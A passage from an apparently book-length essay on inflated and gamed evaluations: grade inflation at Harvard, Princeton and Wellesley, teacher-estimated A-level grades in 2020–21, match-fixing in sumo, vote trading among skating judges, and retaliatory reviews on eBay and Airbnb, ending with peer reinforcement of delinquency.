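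The teachers described several pressures to grade leniently. Students judge a course's grading against other courses, and no teacher wants to be the outlier. Popular courses also bring paid teaching for graduate students and sometimes new posts for the department. Since 2008, all teachers have had to let students rate them, and those without tenure fear that low ratings will cost them their jobs. Harvard's analysis found that grades predict these ratings only slightly and that workload doesn't predict them at all. But teachers believe strictness will hurt them, and that belief is enough to make them lenient.

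Some of the leniency came from kindness. For about a decade, the college had reminded teachers that many students were under stress or had arrived poorly prepared. Many teachers didn't know how to help, so they raised grades.

Once students were sure of an A, they sensibly put their effort into extra courses or clubs. They also avoided courses that might spoil a perfect record, even when those courses interested them more. Prize committees could not distinguish between students with identical averages, so some relied on confidential letters instead. That moves the decision from a public record to private opinion, which is harder to check.

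### Why employers can't just discount the grades

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005; journal version 2007) explains why grade inflation can survive even if employers are perfectly rational. An employer who knows that most Harvard grades are A's could treat an A as ordinary. If inflation fooled nobody, colleges would seem to have no reason for it. But while employers can see how many A's a college gives, they can't see how many of its students deserved them.

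Suppose a college has 100 graduates a year. In a strong year 60 of them are good, and in a weak year only 30 are. One year in three is strong. Employers would pay $60,000 to a graduate they knew to be good and $40,000 to one they knew to be mediocre. These figures are invented but follow the model's rules.

If employers trusted every A, the college could give 60 A's even in a weak year. Thirty mediocre graduates would each earn an extra $20,000, and the good ones would lose nothing. The college would do this in every weak year, and employers would soon stop trusting its grades. Knowing that it always gave 60 A's, they would pay a graduate with an A only about $53,300. The good graduates would then be underpaid. In this example the college cares three times as much about them as about the mediocre ones, perhaps because successful alumni give more money, so it would rather go back to honest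 grades.

These pressures balance when the college inflates its grades in a weak year with probability

$$p = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\varphi_F}{\varphi_U}\cdot\frac{1}{R-1}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of a strong year, $\varphi_F$ and $\varphi_U$ are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and $R$ is how much more the college cares about its good students. Here this gives

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

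so the college inflates in half of its weak years. When employers see 60 A's, they pay $55,000 for each. In an inflated year, 30 mediocre graduates gain $15,000 each and 30 good ones lose $5,000 each. Since the college counts the losses three times, it comes out even.

The college would be better off if it could prove that its grades were honest. Inflation brings it no net benefit in weak years, and in strong years its 60 good graduates earn $5,000 less than they are worth because employers suspect the grades are inflated. A promise to grade honestly wouldn't help, because employers couldn't check it.

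Leniency can also spread between colleges. In some years, a larger number of able people everywhere may decide to get a degree, so employers judge each college partly by the others. If one college gives many A's, it was probably a strong year, which makes A's at other colleges more believable. Employers who know that the first college inflates its grades will also be more sceptical, but in the model this effect is smaller. So when one college becomes more lenient, others can follow more safely. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) also concludes that inflation is contagious. It treats inflation as a free-rider problem, in which a university that helps its weak students ignores the effect on the average quality of people with good grades.

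In the model of Chan and colleagues, however, inflation falls as the number of colleges grows, because employers have more grades to compare, so competition is not the root of the problem. The model explains why grades are too high, but not why they have risen for decades. Chan and colleagues suggest that they have risen because colleges have come to care more about placing all their graduates, relative to what they lose when an employer discovers that an A student is mediocre.

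They suspect this loss is greater in some subjects than in others. If a physics department gives an A to someone who can't do physics, an exam or an employer will probably expose it. It is harder to prove that a sociology department gave an undeserved A. This would help explain why grades are usually lower in the sciences, where they are tied to answers the department does not control.

Some universities print the average grade for each course on students' transcripts. Chan and colleagues doubt that this can end grade inflation, since employers in their model already know the averages. After Cornell began publishing its median grades in 1996, more students chose the lenient courses, which made grades rise faster.

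A fixed share of A's is easier to enforce, because anyone can count them. But if the college in the example gave exactly 30 A's every year, it would do slightly worse by its own standards than it does with inflation, because 30 good students would get B's in every strong year.

### Princeton's targets and Wellesley's ceiling

Princeton and Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, both tried to limit grades in 2004. Princeton's faculty recommended that A-range grades, including A-minus, make up no more than 35% of each department's grades for courses and 55% for independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). Departments never quite met the target for courses. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, 41.8% of course grades between 2010 and 2013 were in the A range.

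The faculty dropped the targets in October 2014. A review committee had found that people often mistook them for quotas, and that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's (Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014)). The committee had not found that lower grades hurt students' chances of getting jobs or graduate school places. Planet Princeton's *Princeton University to Eliminate 'Grade Deflation' Policy* reports that grades had begun to fall a year before the policy, so it is unclear how much the targets achieved.

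From then on, each department set its own standards. The Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025* puts the share of A-range grades at 39.3% in 2005 and 66.7% twenty years later. Clarence Rowley, the engineer who chaired the review, now says his committee may have been "overly optimistic" about leaving grades to departments (Cipriano (2026), in *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*).

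Some Princeton professors think students have earned the higher grades. Smita Brunnermeier, an economist, told Cipriano that exam answers and theses in her department had improved because students now have far more resources. That is possible, but a department that sets and marks its own exams can't settle the question by itself. Adding a second marker from the same department doesn't seem to help much. More than one professor usually assesses a Princeton thesis, yet in eight of the ten largest departments over 94% of students got a B or better on theirs.

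Wellesley's rule was stricter. The average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students could not exceed 3.33, or a B+, unless the teacher wrote to the administration to explain why. The science departments and the economics department were already below this ceiling, so only the others had to change. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) measures the rule's effects by comparing how grades, enrolments and ratings changed in the two sets of departments between 1998 and 2008.

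Grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade relative to the others. The chance of a straight A fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Teachers mostly gave more B's and did not balance their A's with more very low grades.

As a result, enrolment in the courses under the ceiling fell by almost a fifth relative to the other departments, and the number of students who majored in the affected subjects fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which had no ceiling, showed no such fall at the time, so the subjects had not simply become less popular. These figures somewhat overstate what each department lost, because a student who moves from sociology to economics lowers enrolment in one and raises it in the other, which widens the gap between them by two students. Students mostly moved to economics, and the science departments, which many reformers hope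 to help, gained less.

Students also gave lower ratings to teachers in the affected departments. The share who "strongly recommended" their professor fell by about five percentage points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend them rose from 5% to about 7%. In most courses it is hard to know whether high grades cause high ratings, because good teaching could produce both. Wellesley forced grades down, so the drop in ratings there is much better evidence that students punish strict teachers, though the punishment was fairly mild.

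Under the ceiling, grades in these departments fell about twice as much as average for Black students and for students who had entered with the lowest test scores. Butcher and colleagues suggest this may be because generous grading had hidden gaps in learning, which the college could now address, or because the extra pressure over grades made those students perform worse.

Students and recent graduates also worried about competing with people from colleges with higher grades. They knew of online job applications that blocked anyone with an average below 3.5. Butcher and colleagues compare the ceiling to "unilateral disarmament" and suggest that colleges consider acting together. Wellesley kept the ceiling for 15 years, then rescinded it from autumn 2019 (Wellesley College's *About the Grading Policy*).

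### Harvard votes for a cap

Claybaugh's report at first led teachers to grade more strictly by choice, and the share of A's at Harvard fell by seven percentage points that semester, to 53%. But she told colleagues that student ratings "plummeted" for teachers who had given harder grades (Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Postpone Vote on Grade Inflation Reforms*). She gave no figure there, and her own report had found only a weak link between grades and ratings. These could both be true if students accept a course that has always been hard but resent a teacher who suddenly becomes stricter than the rest.

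In February 2026, a faculty subcommittee proposed limiting A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four. The extra four were meant for small courses, which tend to attract advanced and motivated students (Subcommittee on Grading's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026)). A lecture course with 150 students could give 34 A's, a seminar of ten could give six, and a class of five could give everyone an A. Shieber, who chaired the subcommittee, expected A's to fall to about 35% of grades, close to their level in 2011, and said about 60% of courses already met the limit.

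His colleague Alisha Holland argued that informal appeals have small and temporary effects, and that junior teachers risk the most when they grade strictly on their own. Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* records her saying that a cap "binds us all equally". Under a cap, a strict teacher no longer has to explain why other teachers grade more leniently.

In May, the faculty voted 458 to 201 to approve the cap, which takes effect in autumn 2027. They also voted 498 to 157 to award honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their average grade (Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). A student who comes top of a hard course will therefore no longer fall behind one who got an easy A.

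In a survey by the students' association, 85% of respondents had rejected the cap. Richard Thomas, a classicist, feared that it would make students compete in small classes where they should be learning together. Stephanie Burt, an English professor, agreed that it could discourage group work but thought the cap was still worth it (Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*).

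Teachers can still get around the cap. It does not limit A-minuses, so grades could crowd there instead. Teachers may also opt out by marking work only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (October 2026) reported that some arts courses were considering dropping letter grades. Others were replacing what the newspaper called "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures of performance, which is closer to what the reformers wanted.

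The philosopher Susanna Rinard voted for the cap on A's, although she still has nightmares about exams. In her department, the share of A's had risen from 30% to 66% in ten years. Because the cap limits how many A's she can give, she now has to design assessments that single out a few top students but still let everyone who does excellent work get an A-minus (Rinard 2026, *I Voted for the Cap on A's*).

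Harvard will review the policy after three years. The subcommittee hopes that other universities will follow, which would spare Harvard's students the disadvantage that Wellesley's students worried about. Princeton's dean told Cipriano that Princeton had no plans to change its policy.

### What lenient teachers cost their students

Students might still welcome high grades if the only effect were to make graduates harder to tell apart. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects in high school records from Los Angeles and Maryland. They estimated how much higher each teacher's grades were than students' test scores and backgrounds would predict. In Maryland, they could also follow students into college and work.

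The researchers compared students whose maths and English teachers differed in leniency by one standard deviation, a typical gap between teachers. In Los Angeles, a year with the more lenient teachers lowered the next year's test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. In Maryland, the effect on scores was much smaller, but students with the more lenient teachers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to enter college the year after high school, and they earned about $56 to $145 less a year over the next six years.

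These losses are small for each student but add up across a teacher's students. Denning and colleagues estimate that a more lenient teacher costs a single year's students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or roughly $2,400 for each of about 90 students. The estimate assumes that the early percentage loss continues for life, although most students' records end within a few years.

Leniency had different effects at the pass mark. Teachers who were more willing to turn a fail into a pass reduced the number of students who repeated a year and slightly raised the number who finished high school. They had no effect on later test scores and little lasting effect on earnings. A student who can get an A for less work will probably do less, but one who is close to failing may need the pass to stay in school.

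Schools did not assign teachers at random, so the results could partly reflect other differences between classes. Denning and colleagues controlled for students' earlier scores, grades and absences, and for how much each teacher usually raised scores, since lenient teachers tended to be somewhat worse at raising them. If the remaining effect is real, it meets even Wang and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, which requires actual quality to fall as the score rises.

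Economists have also made a case for grade inflation. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics website, schools that are free to inflate grades have more reason to improve their teaching and students have more reason to work, so employers could be better off than under perfectly honest grades. This is a theoretical result about schools. The evidence from Los Angeles and Maryland is about individual teachers, so it doesn't refute the theory, but it does suggest that students with an easy marker learn a little less.

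### When British teachers replaced the examiners

American universities have never had outside examiners, so it is hard to tell what their grades would be with them. British schools allow a better comparison. Most students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who want to go to university take A-levels at 18. Examiners who have never met the students normally mark the papers for exam boards that the schools do not control. The boards then decide how many marks each grade requires. They use the students' results at 16 as a guide, so the national share of top grades usually changes little from year to year.

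In March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, and teachers had to estimate the grades. Exams returned in 2022. The share of top grades, A and A*, changed as follows:

| Year | Who decided the grades | Top grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outside examiners | about 25% |
| 2020 | Teachers, after an algorithm failed | over 38% |
| 2021 | Teachers | over 44% |
| 2022 | Outside examiners, deliberately lenient | about 36% |
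| 2023 | Outside examiners | about 27% |

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous and prepared an algorithm to correct for it. Each school sent in a grade for every student and a ranking of the students in each subject. The algorithm used the ranking but, in large classes, ignored the grades. It began with the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, then adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse at 16 than earlier ones. Without the finer details, the share of students who would get each grade was

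$$\text{share} = h + (e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{past}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of students who got that grade in earlier years, and the $e$ terms are the shares predicted from results at 16 for this year's students and for the earlier ones. Suppose 20% of a school's history students got an A in earlier years, and the predictions are 25% for this year's class and 22% for past classes. The algorithm then allows 23% of this year's class an A. In a class of 30, the top seven students in the teacher's ranking get an A and the eighth gets a B, even if the teacher thinks the eighth student's work deserves an A.

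This stopped the inflation. On results day, about 28% of grades were A or A*, only slightly more than in 2019. But nearly 40% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates, and many students lost university places as a result. An outstanding student could miss a top grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. The algorithm left teachers' grades unchanged for very small classes, because past results were too unreliable to use there. This favoured private schools, which have more such classes. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the algorithm four days after results day, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

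Better teaching can't plausibly explain the rise. Until March, the students of 2020 had followed much the same course as those of 2019, and there is no reason to think they knew far more. The main change was who judged them. The students of 2021 had lost months of normal schooling, yet their grades were higher still.

Teachers could have been honest and still produced much of the increase. Imagine 100 students who each have an even chance of getting an A, depending on the questions and how well they slept. About 50 of them will get an A in an exam. Their teachers can't know which 50, and if they give each student the grade they could get on a good day, all 100 get an A. To match the exam results, the teachers would have to mark down half of the students without being able to say why they chose those students. Few people who know the students would do that, and outside examiners don't have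 to because they only mark the answers on the paper.

The assessments also changed in 2021. Teachers tested students only on what they had been taught, and could base the grade on coursework, mock exams or class tests. Students who would have done badly in one long exam had several chances to show their best work. This may account for part of the rise between 2020 and 2021, but not for the larger rise the year before, when nobody sat a new assessment.

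Self-interest probably also played some part. A strict school risked putting its students behind those from generous schools in the competition for university places, just as a strict college does in the model. In 2020, teachers also knew that an algorithm would check their grades, so they may have thought a little optimism would do no harm. But the government had suspended the league tables that rank schools by their results, which removed one of the usual reasons to want high grades. We can't tell from the national totals how much self-interest mattered compared with kindness.

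The fall after 2021 is weaker evidence than the rise. Ofqual had decided in advance to lower grades in two steps, first to about halfway between the 2019 and 2021 levels, then close to the 2019 level. The 27% figure for 2023 therefore partly reflects a choice about where to set the grade boundaries, and we can't infer from it how many of 2021's students would have earned a top grade in an exam.

The 2020 algorithm and the 2023 exams gave out almost the same share of top grades, but only the exam grades were kept. Both limited the national total, but in 2023 a stranger had read each student's exam papers, so a disappointed student could ask to have the work reviewed. In 2020 only the teacher had judged the student's own work, and the algorithm overrode that judgement without using any of the work as input.

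## Traded favours in sumo, figure skating and online markets

Some sumo wrestlers have traded wins, which is possible because the audience can see who won a bout but not whether the loser was trying. Skating judges have traded marks, and online buyers and sellers have traded good reviews, or at least kept quiet about bad experiences. In each case, either the rules or the amount of outside attention changed at a known time, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

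### The price of an eighth win

A top-level sumo tournament has 66 wrestlers, who fight 15 bouts each. The results change their ranks, and rank determines pay. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that an ordinary win moves a wrestler up about three places, while the eighth win moves him up about 11. A wrestler with eight wins is sure to rise, and one with seven falls.

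One place in the sumo rankings is worth roughly $3,000 a year. When a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets an opponent with eight wins and six losses on the last day of a tournament, a win is worth about $33,000 a year to the first wrestler, but a loss costs his opponent only about $9,000. If the opponent loses on purpose, together they gain about $24,000 a year, which they can share. No court would enforce the deal, so they need some other reason to trust each other.

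Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 bouts, almost all of those fought at the top level between January 1989 and January 2000. If the wrestlers were equally good and every bout were honest, 19.6% of them would finish a tournament with seven wins and another 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. On day 15, the final day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13, 5 on day 12 and zero on day 11.

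An excess of 25 points means that these wrestlers won about three quarters of their final bouts instead of half. If a share $f$ of the bouts was rigged and the rest were even contests, then

$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If rigging explained the whole excess, half of these final-day bouts would have been rigged. But a wrestler who badly needs to win may simply fight harder.

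The next time the same two men met, the one who had won when he needed to was about 10 percentage points less likely to win than in their surrounding bouts, which extra effort doesn't explain. By the meeting after that, the results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed a win and failed to get it showed no such dip, presumably because they had no favour to return. On average, a wrestler who threw a bout got back only about two thirds of a win, so he must have received something else as well. There were rumours of cash payments in the sport, but the data could not show whether they were true.

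Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met and only one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts involving a supposedly honest man, neither wrestler won clearly more often than usual when he needed the win. Deals also seem to have involved whole stables, the groups in which wrestlers live and train. A wrestler who needed a win was more likely to get it if others in that position had done unusually well in bouts between the same two stables.

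The evidence gave less support to some predictions about how the wrestlers enforced their deals. Pairs who met often should have found it easier to punish each other for breaking a deal, but they showed no more sign of rigging than other pairs. Wrestlers in their last year, who would soon be unable to return favours, did only slightly worse than others when they needed a win, and that difference could be due to chance.

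### When reporters were watching

Wrestlers accused their sport of match-fixing twice during these 11 years, in the spring of 1996 and in late 1999, and newspapers covered the story widely. In the three tournaments that Duggan and Levitt judged most likely to have been affected by the publicity, wrestlers who needed a win did no better than chance. The excess wins also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's prizes, worth $20,000 to $100,000, and so had his own reason to win.

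Three tournaments are a small sample, and they don't show how long the wrestlers stayed honest after the reporters lost interest. But the pattern is hard to explain by effort, since a wrestler needs his eighth win just as much when the press is watching. The difference was that people outside the sport were now looking for suspicious results. The rules were the same, and the results were no more public than before.

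Until then, public results had probably helped the wrestlers collude. Each man could see at once whether the other had kept his promise, while a spectator learned almost nothing from a single loss. It takes thousands of bouts to see that wrestlers win too often when they need to, and even then nobody can tell which bouts were rigged.

Sumo officials dismissed the accusations as inventions by disgraced former wrestlers, and had punished nobody when the study appeared. Then in early 2011, police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the results of bouts. The sumo association cancelled its March tournament and forced more than twenty wrestlers and stable-masters out of the sport. Win rates were already strong evidence that rigging was common, but the association needed evidence like the messages to punish individuals.

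Duggan and Levitt also suggest removing the motive by making the eighth win worth three places, like any other, so that a wrestler one win short would have nothing extra to offer his opponent. They suspect that the association may have kept the old system because it makes the last days of a tournament more exciting by letting otherwise unimportant bouts decide whether a wrestler rises or falls.

### Anonymous marks in figure skating

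At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for Russian support for French ice dancers. She later took this back, but the organisers gave the Canadian runners-up a second set of gold medals. The 1998 Olympics had also produced a vote-trading scandal. The International Skating Union responded with several changes to its judging system, including hiding which judge had given which mark.

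The reasoning was the same as for a secret ballot. If two skating judges agree to favour each other's skaters, neither can check whether the other has done so.

But hiding the marks from Anna also hid them from journalists, spectators and rival teams. Before the reform, anyone could compare a judge's marks with the rest of the panel's and ask why one country's skaters always did so well with that judge. Afterwards, people could still see which countries had judges on the panel, but not which marks each judge had given.

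Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, therefore measured how much skaters gain when a judge from their own country is on the panel. That gain includes any help from the judge and any votes obtained from colleagues. It grew slightly after the reform.

This fits the idea that anonymity had two opposite effects. It made deals between judges harder to enforce, but it also protected judges who favoured skaters from their own country, and they had no deals to enforce. The measure combines favouritism with vote trading, so trading may have declined while favouritism rose by more. The union also made other changes at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of anonymity. In 2016 it went back to publishing which judge gave each mark.

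Making marks public does little to curb bias if the people with power over the judges approve of that bias. Before the reform, figure skating had the same kind of public record of marks as ski jumping, but national federations chose the skating judges, and those who favoured their own country were more likely to be sent to the Olympics. Ski jumping chose its judges centrally, and biased judges were less likely to go. Ski jumping judges also tended to offset a colleague's bias with their own marks, whereas skating judges appeared to vote in blocs.

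Both sports also discarded extreme marks, to limit the harm one biased judge could do. Skating discarded too many, and this may have encouraged trading. If a panel discards Anna's very high mark for her own skater, she can help that skater only by getting other judges to raise their marks.

### Retaliation on eBay

Online traders have a milder version of the same problem. Until spring 2007, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Suppose Anna sells Ben a camera that turns out to be scratched. He would like to warn other buyers, but she can retaliate with a negative rating of him. About half of eBay's traders had both bought and sold at least five times, so Ben may well need a good record himself. He keeps quiet, and Anna's record stays clean even though the two never agreed to protect each other.

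Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. When both ratings were negative or neutral, or a trader later withdrew them, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with one of their own, and about three days to answer a positive rating with a negative one.

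Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of cases in which both sides left a rating. The threat of it did more damage, because unhappy buyers who expected retaliation said nothing. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, yet two thirds of users with any ratings had a perfect record.

Reciprocity also led people to rate many honest transactions that they would otherwise have left unrated, because a seller who gave a satisfied buyer a good rating often got one back. eBay wanted to stop the retaliation without losing these ratings. It considered hiding both ratings until each side had submitted one, but instead kept the old ratings and added new ones that only buyers could give. Buyers could give up to five points each for the item's description, the seller's communication, the speed of delivery and the shipping charges. A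 seller saw only the averages, and only after at least ten ratings, so she couldn't tell who had marked her down.

The old ratings hardly changed in the first ten weeks, but buyers used the new ones to make criticisms they had been afraid to make openly. Most sellers still had a perfect record under the old system, but very few had a perfect average under the new one. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still gave a positive rating in public. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave both the lowest detailed rating and a negative public one. Sellers with good detailed ratings also became more likely to sell their goods, and those with poor ones less likely, but eBay asked the researchers not to publish the size of this effect.

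Before the change, Bolton and colleagues tested both designs in a laboratory with 192 students. After each auction, the seller chose the quality of the goods the winning buyer would get. Buyers had no way to cheat, so a seller who gave a buyer a negative rating could only be retaliating. With eBay's old system, the students realised 47% of the possible value of their trades. The detailed ratings raised this by 27%. Hiding both ratings until the end raised it by 16%, though this increase could have been chance. Hiding them also led people to give fewer ratings.

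RentACoder, a site where customers hired programmers, had made a similar change in May 2005. After it began to hide both ratings, the correlation between the ratings that customers and programmers gave each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The average rating stayed about the same, so raters had become more independent but not much harsher.

eBay went further in 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all.

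The detailed ratings on eBay and the anonymous marks in skating both hid the names of the people who gave them, but this worked much better on eBay, probably because the public wanted to know about the sellers, not the buyers who rated them. The main danger was that honest buyers would be afraid to speak. Hiding their names removed that danger and still let everyone see how each seller had done. In skating, the judges were under suspicion, so hiding their names removed the information the public needed. It would have been better to hide each judge's marks from the other judges and show them only to an independent investigator, since the other judges can read anything that is made public.

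### Airbnb reveals both reviews at once

Airbnb hosts and guests review each other. Before July 2014, they had 30 days to do so, and each review appeared as soon as it was submitted, according to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021). The new rule gave them 14 days and kept reviews hidden until both were in or the time was up, then made them public. Neither side can now read the other's review before writing their own, so they can't use their review to retaliate.

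Airbnb first tried the rule on a random selection of hosts in May and June 2014. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) compared these hosts with hosts under the old rule. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons from eBay or skating because the two groups did business at the same time on the same site.

| Guests' reviews of hosts | Old rule | New rule |
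|---|---|---|
| Share with five stars | 74% | 73% |
| Share with negative text | 13% | 14% |

These effects are real but very small, with the average rating from guests falling by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. The clearest sign of less retaliation is that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020, *Tit for Tat?*). People became a little more willing to criticise, but had less chance to retaliate. When Airbnb introduced the rule for everyone, the share of five-star ratings fell slightly and the shares of three- and four-star ratings rose.

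The rule also led people to review sooner. Those who knew that the other side had already reviewed them had to write their own review or wait before they could read it. Hosts became 74% more likely to respond within a day of the guest's review, and guests became 39% more likely to respond that quickly to the host's. Both also wrote more reviews overall, unlike the students in the eBay experiment. Curiosity may explain the difference, because the students learned what the other side had said even if they gave no rating themselves.

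More honest reviews do not seem to have changed who did business on Airbnb. Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the rule helped guests avoid bad hosts, and Fradkin says in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that they detected no effect on market outcomes. If only one review in a hundred drops from five stars, most guests will choose the same home as before.

A second experiment suggests that missing reviews distorted the ratings more than retaliation did. Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had still not reviewed their host many days after a trip. Holtz and Fradkin report that the coupon raised the number of reviews by 70% and lowered the share with five stars by eight percentage points. The guests in this experiment had been slow to write, so they were not typical. But those who reviewed because of the coupon seem to have been less happy than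 those who reviewed without one, and hiding reviews for two weeks does nothing to prompt such guests to write one.

### Kindness in public

Public ratings tend to rise even without retaliation. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance workers, they rose steadily from 2005 to 2014, by which time more than 80% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Some of the increase could mean that customers were more satisfied, but in a 2017 version of the study, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35% to 45% of it to lower standards.

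Their best evidence comes from a marketplace that introduced a new kind of rating. At first these ratings were private and people were candid. When the marketplace began publishing them, the ratings started to inflate. The service had not suddenly improved, so the likely cause is that raters knew their ratings could now harm someone's business.

Filippas and colleagues think most raters are trying to be kind. They don't want a freelancer to lose the next job over a small complaint, so they give a rating slightly above average. This pushes the average up, and the old average becomes a bad rating that people are even more reluctant to give. Harvard's grades rose through the same tacit inflation.

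Anonymity would probably not prevent it, because an anonymous bad rating can lose a freelancer just as much work as a signed one. This is also a reason for caution about eBay's detailed ratings, which were only weeks old when Bolton and colleagues measured them. Holtz and Fradkin suggest that platforms show how each person's rating compares with other people's, or rely more on private ratings. Private ratings are more candid, but customers would have to trust the platform to act on complaints they can't read.

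## Insular groups that reward what outsiders punish

Members of a gang or a sect may want only admiration from each other, and may give it for things that outsiders condemn. The sociologist Albert Cohen explained in his 1955 book *Delinquent Boys* how such a group could begin. Schools reward patience, good manners and good marks. A boy who does badly by all of these standards can do little about it alone, but if he meets others with the same problem, they can admire one another for toughness and daring, and for defying the teachers who look down on them.

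Anna praised Ben's reports whether or not she had read them, whereas a boy in Cohen's group may have to steal a car before his friends admire him. He has earned their admiration, but by a standard that suits the group because its members can meet it. Outsiders who call this cheating assume that the school's standard is the right one. That assumption is easy to accept when somebody's car is stolen, but harder to accept in other cases.

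### Boys who laugh at the same things

If friends reward each other for breaking rules, their conversations should show it. Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues (1996), in *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships*, filmed 186 boys aged 13 and 14 talking with their friends. They noted whether each topic was ordinary or involved breaking rules, and whether the listener laughed or paused. They then applied the matching law, a rule from research on learning, which says that people divide their behaviour in proportion to the rewards it brings. In its simplest form, this would mean

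$$\frac{T_r}{T_r+T_o} = \frac{L_r}{L_r+L_o}$$

where $T_r$ and $T_o$ are the amounts of talk about breaking rules and about ordinary things, and $L_r$ and $L_o$ are the laughs that each gets. If three quarters of the laughs follow stories about things like shoplifting, about three quarters of the talk should be about such things. The researchers did find a straight-line relationship between how much the boys talked about breaking rules and how often this got a positive reaction.

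When both boys in a pair had an arrest record, laughter and talk about breaking rules tended to prompt each other. When only one or neither had a record, laughter went with ordinary talk instead. One law-abiding friend may therefore be enough to change what gets a laugh, though delinquent boys who have such friends probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

Over the next two years, the boys whose friends rewarded talk about breaking rules reported larger increases in delinquency, even after Dishion and colleagues allowed for how delinquent they already were. But the researchers did not assign the friendships, so boys who were already heading for trouble may have sought out friends who found rule-breaking funny.

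Controlled studies of treatment programmes provide stronger evidence. *When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) describes two studies of programmes that brought teenagers together in groups to help them. These teenagers went on to behave worse than the control groups and had more problems as adults. High-risk teenagers were especially vulnerable. McCord had followed up boys from an older project that sent some of them to summer camps. She suspected that the boys who went to camp had done badly because they bragged to each other there about delinquency and got approval for it.

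Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cast doubt on how common such harm is. Youth Today, a publication for people who work with young people, reported that others seemed to have applied the theory more broadly than the researchers intended. Two harmful programmes show that group treatment can backfire, but not that it usually does. The outcome probably depends largely on how adults run the group and who else is in it. In after-school programmes, teenagers encouraged each other's delinquency more during loosely structured activities. High-risk boys who joined groups of better-behaved boys became less antisocial.

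The status a boy wins from delinquent friends may be worth little elsewhere. *Beyond deviancy-training* (2019) followed 184 people from age 13 to 27. Those with deviant friends got on worse and worse with their peers during adolescence, even after controlling for their own delinquency. If other teenagers avoid such a boy, he has more reason to please the few who admire him.

### Rules that hardly anyone believes in

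The boys on film presumably found the stories funny. But people also praise and punish each other in support of rules that most of them privately dislike. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, offer an explanation. Someone who follows a rule only to be accepted will worry that the true believers can tell, and criticising people who break the rule is an easy way to look sincere. For example, a student who pretends to admire an incomprehensible scholar can sneer at people who don't, which gives other students a reason to pretend as well. Publicly enforcing a rule that one privately opposes is called *false enforcement*.

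To find out whether such a rule could spread, Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each of whom could see only their eight nearest neighbours. A few were true believers, who always obeyed the rule and put pressure on their neighbours if at least two of them did not. Everyone else opposed the rule with a strength $S$ somewhere between 0 and 0.38. Let $n$ be the number of neighbours who enforce the rule, minus the number who enforce the opposite. An opponent then

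$$\text{obeys if } \frac{n}{8} > S, \qquad \text{and also enforces if } \frac{n}{8} > S + \frac{1}{8}$$

The extra eighth is the added pressure it takes to make someone enforce the rule as well as obey it. If Ben's $S$ is 0.2, two enforcers next to him create a pressure of 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so he obeys. Three create a pressure of 0.375, which is more than 0.325 (0.2 plus the extra 0.125), so he starts to enforce the rule too.

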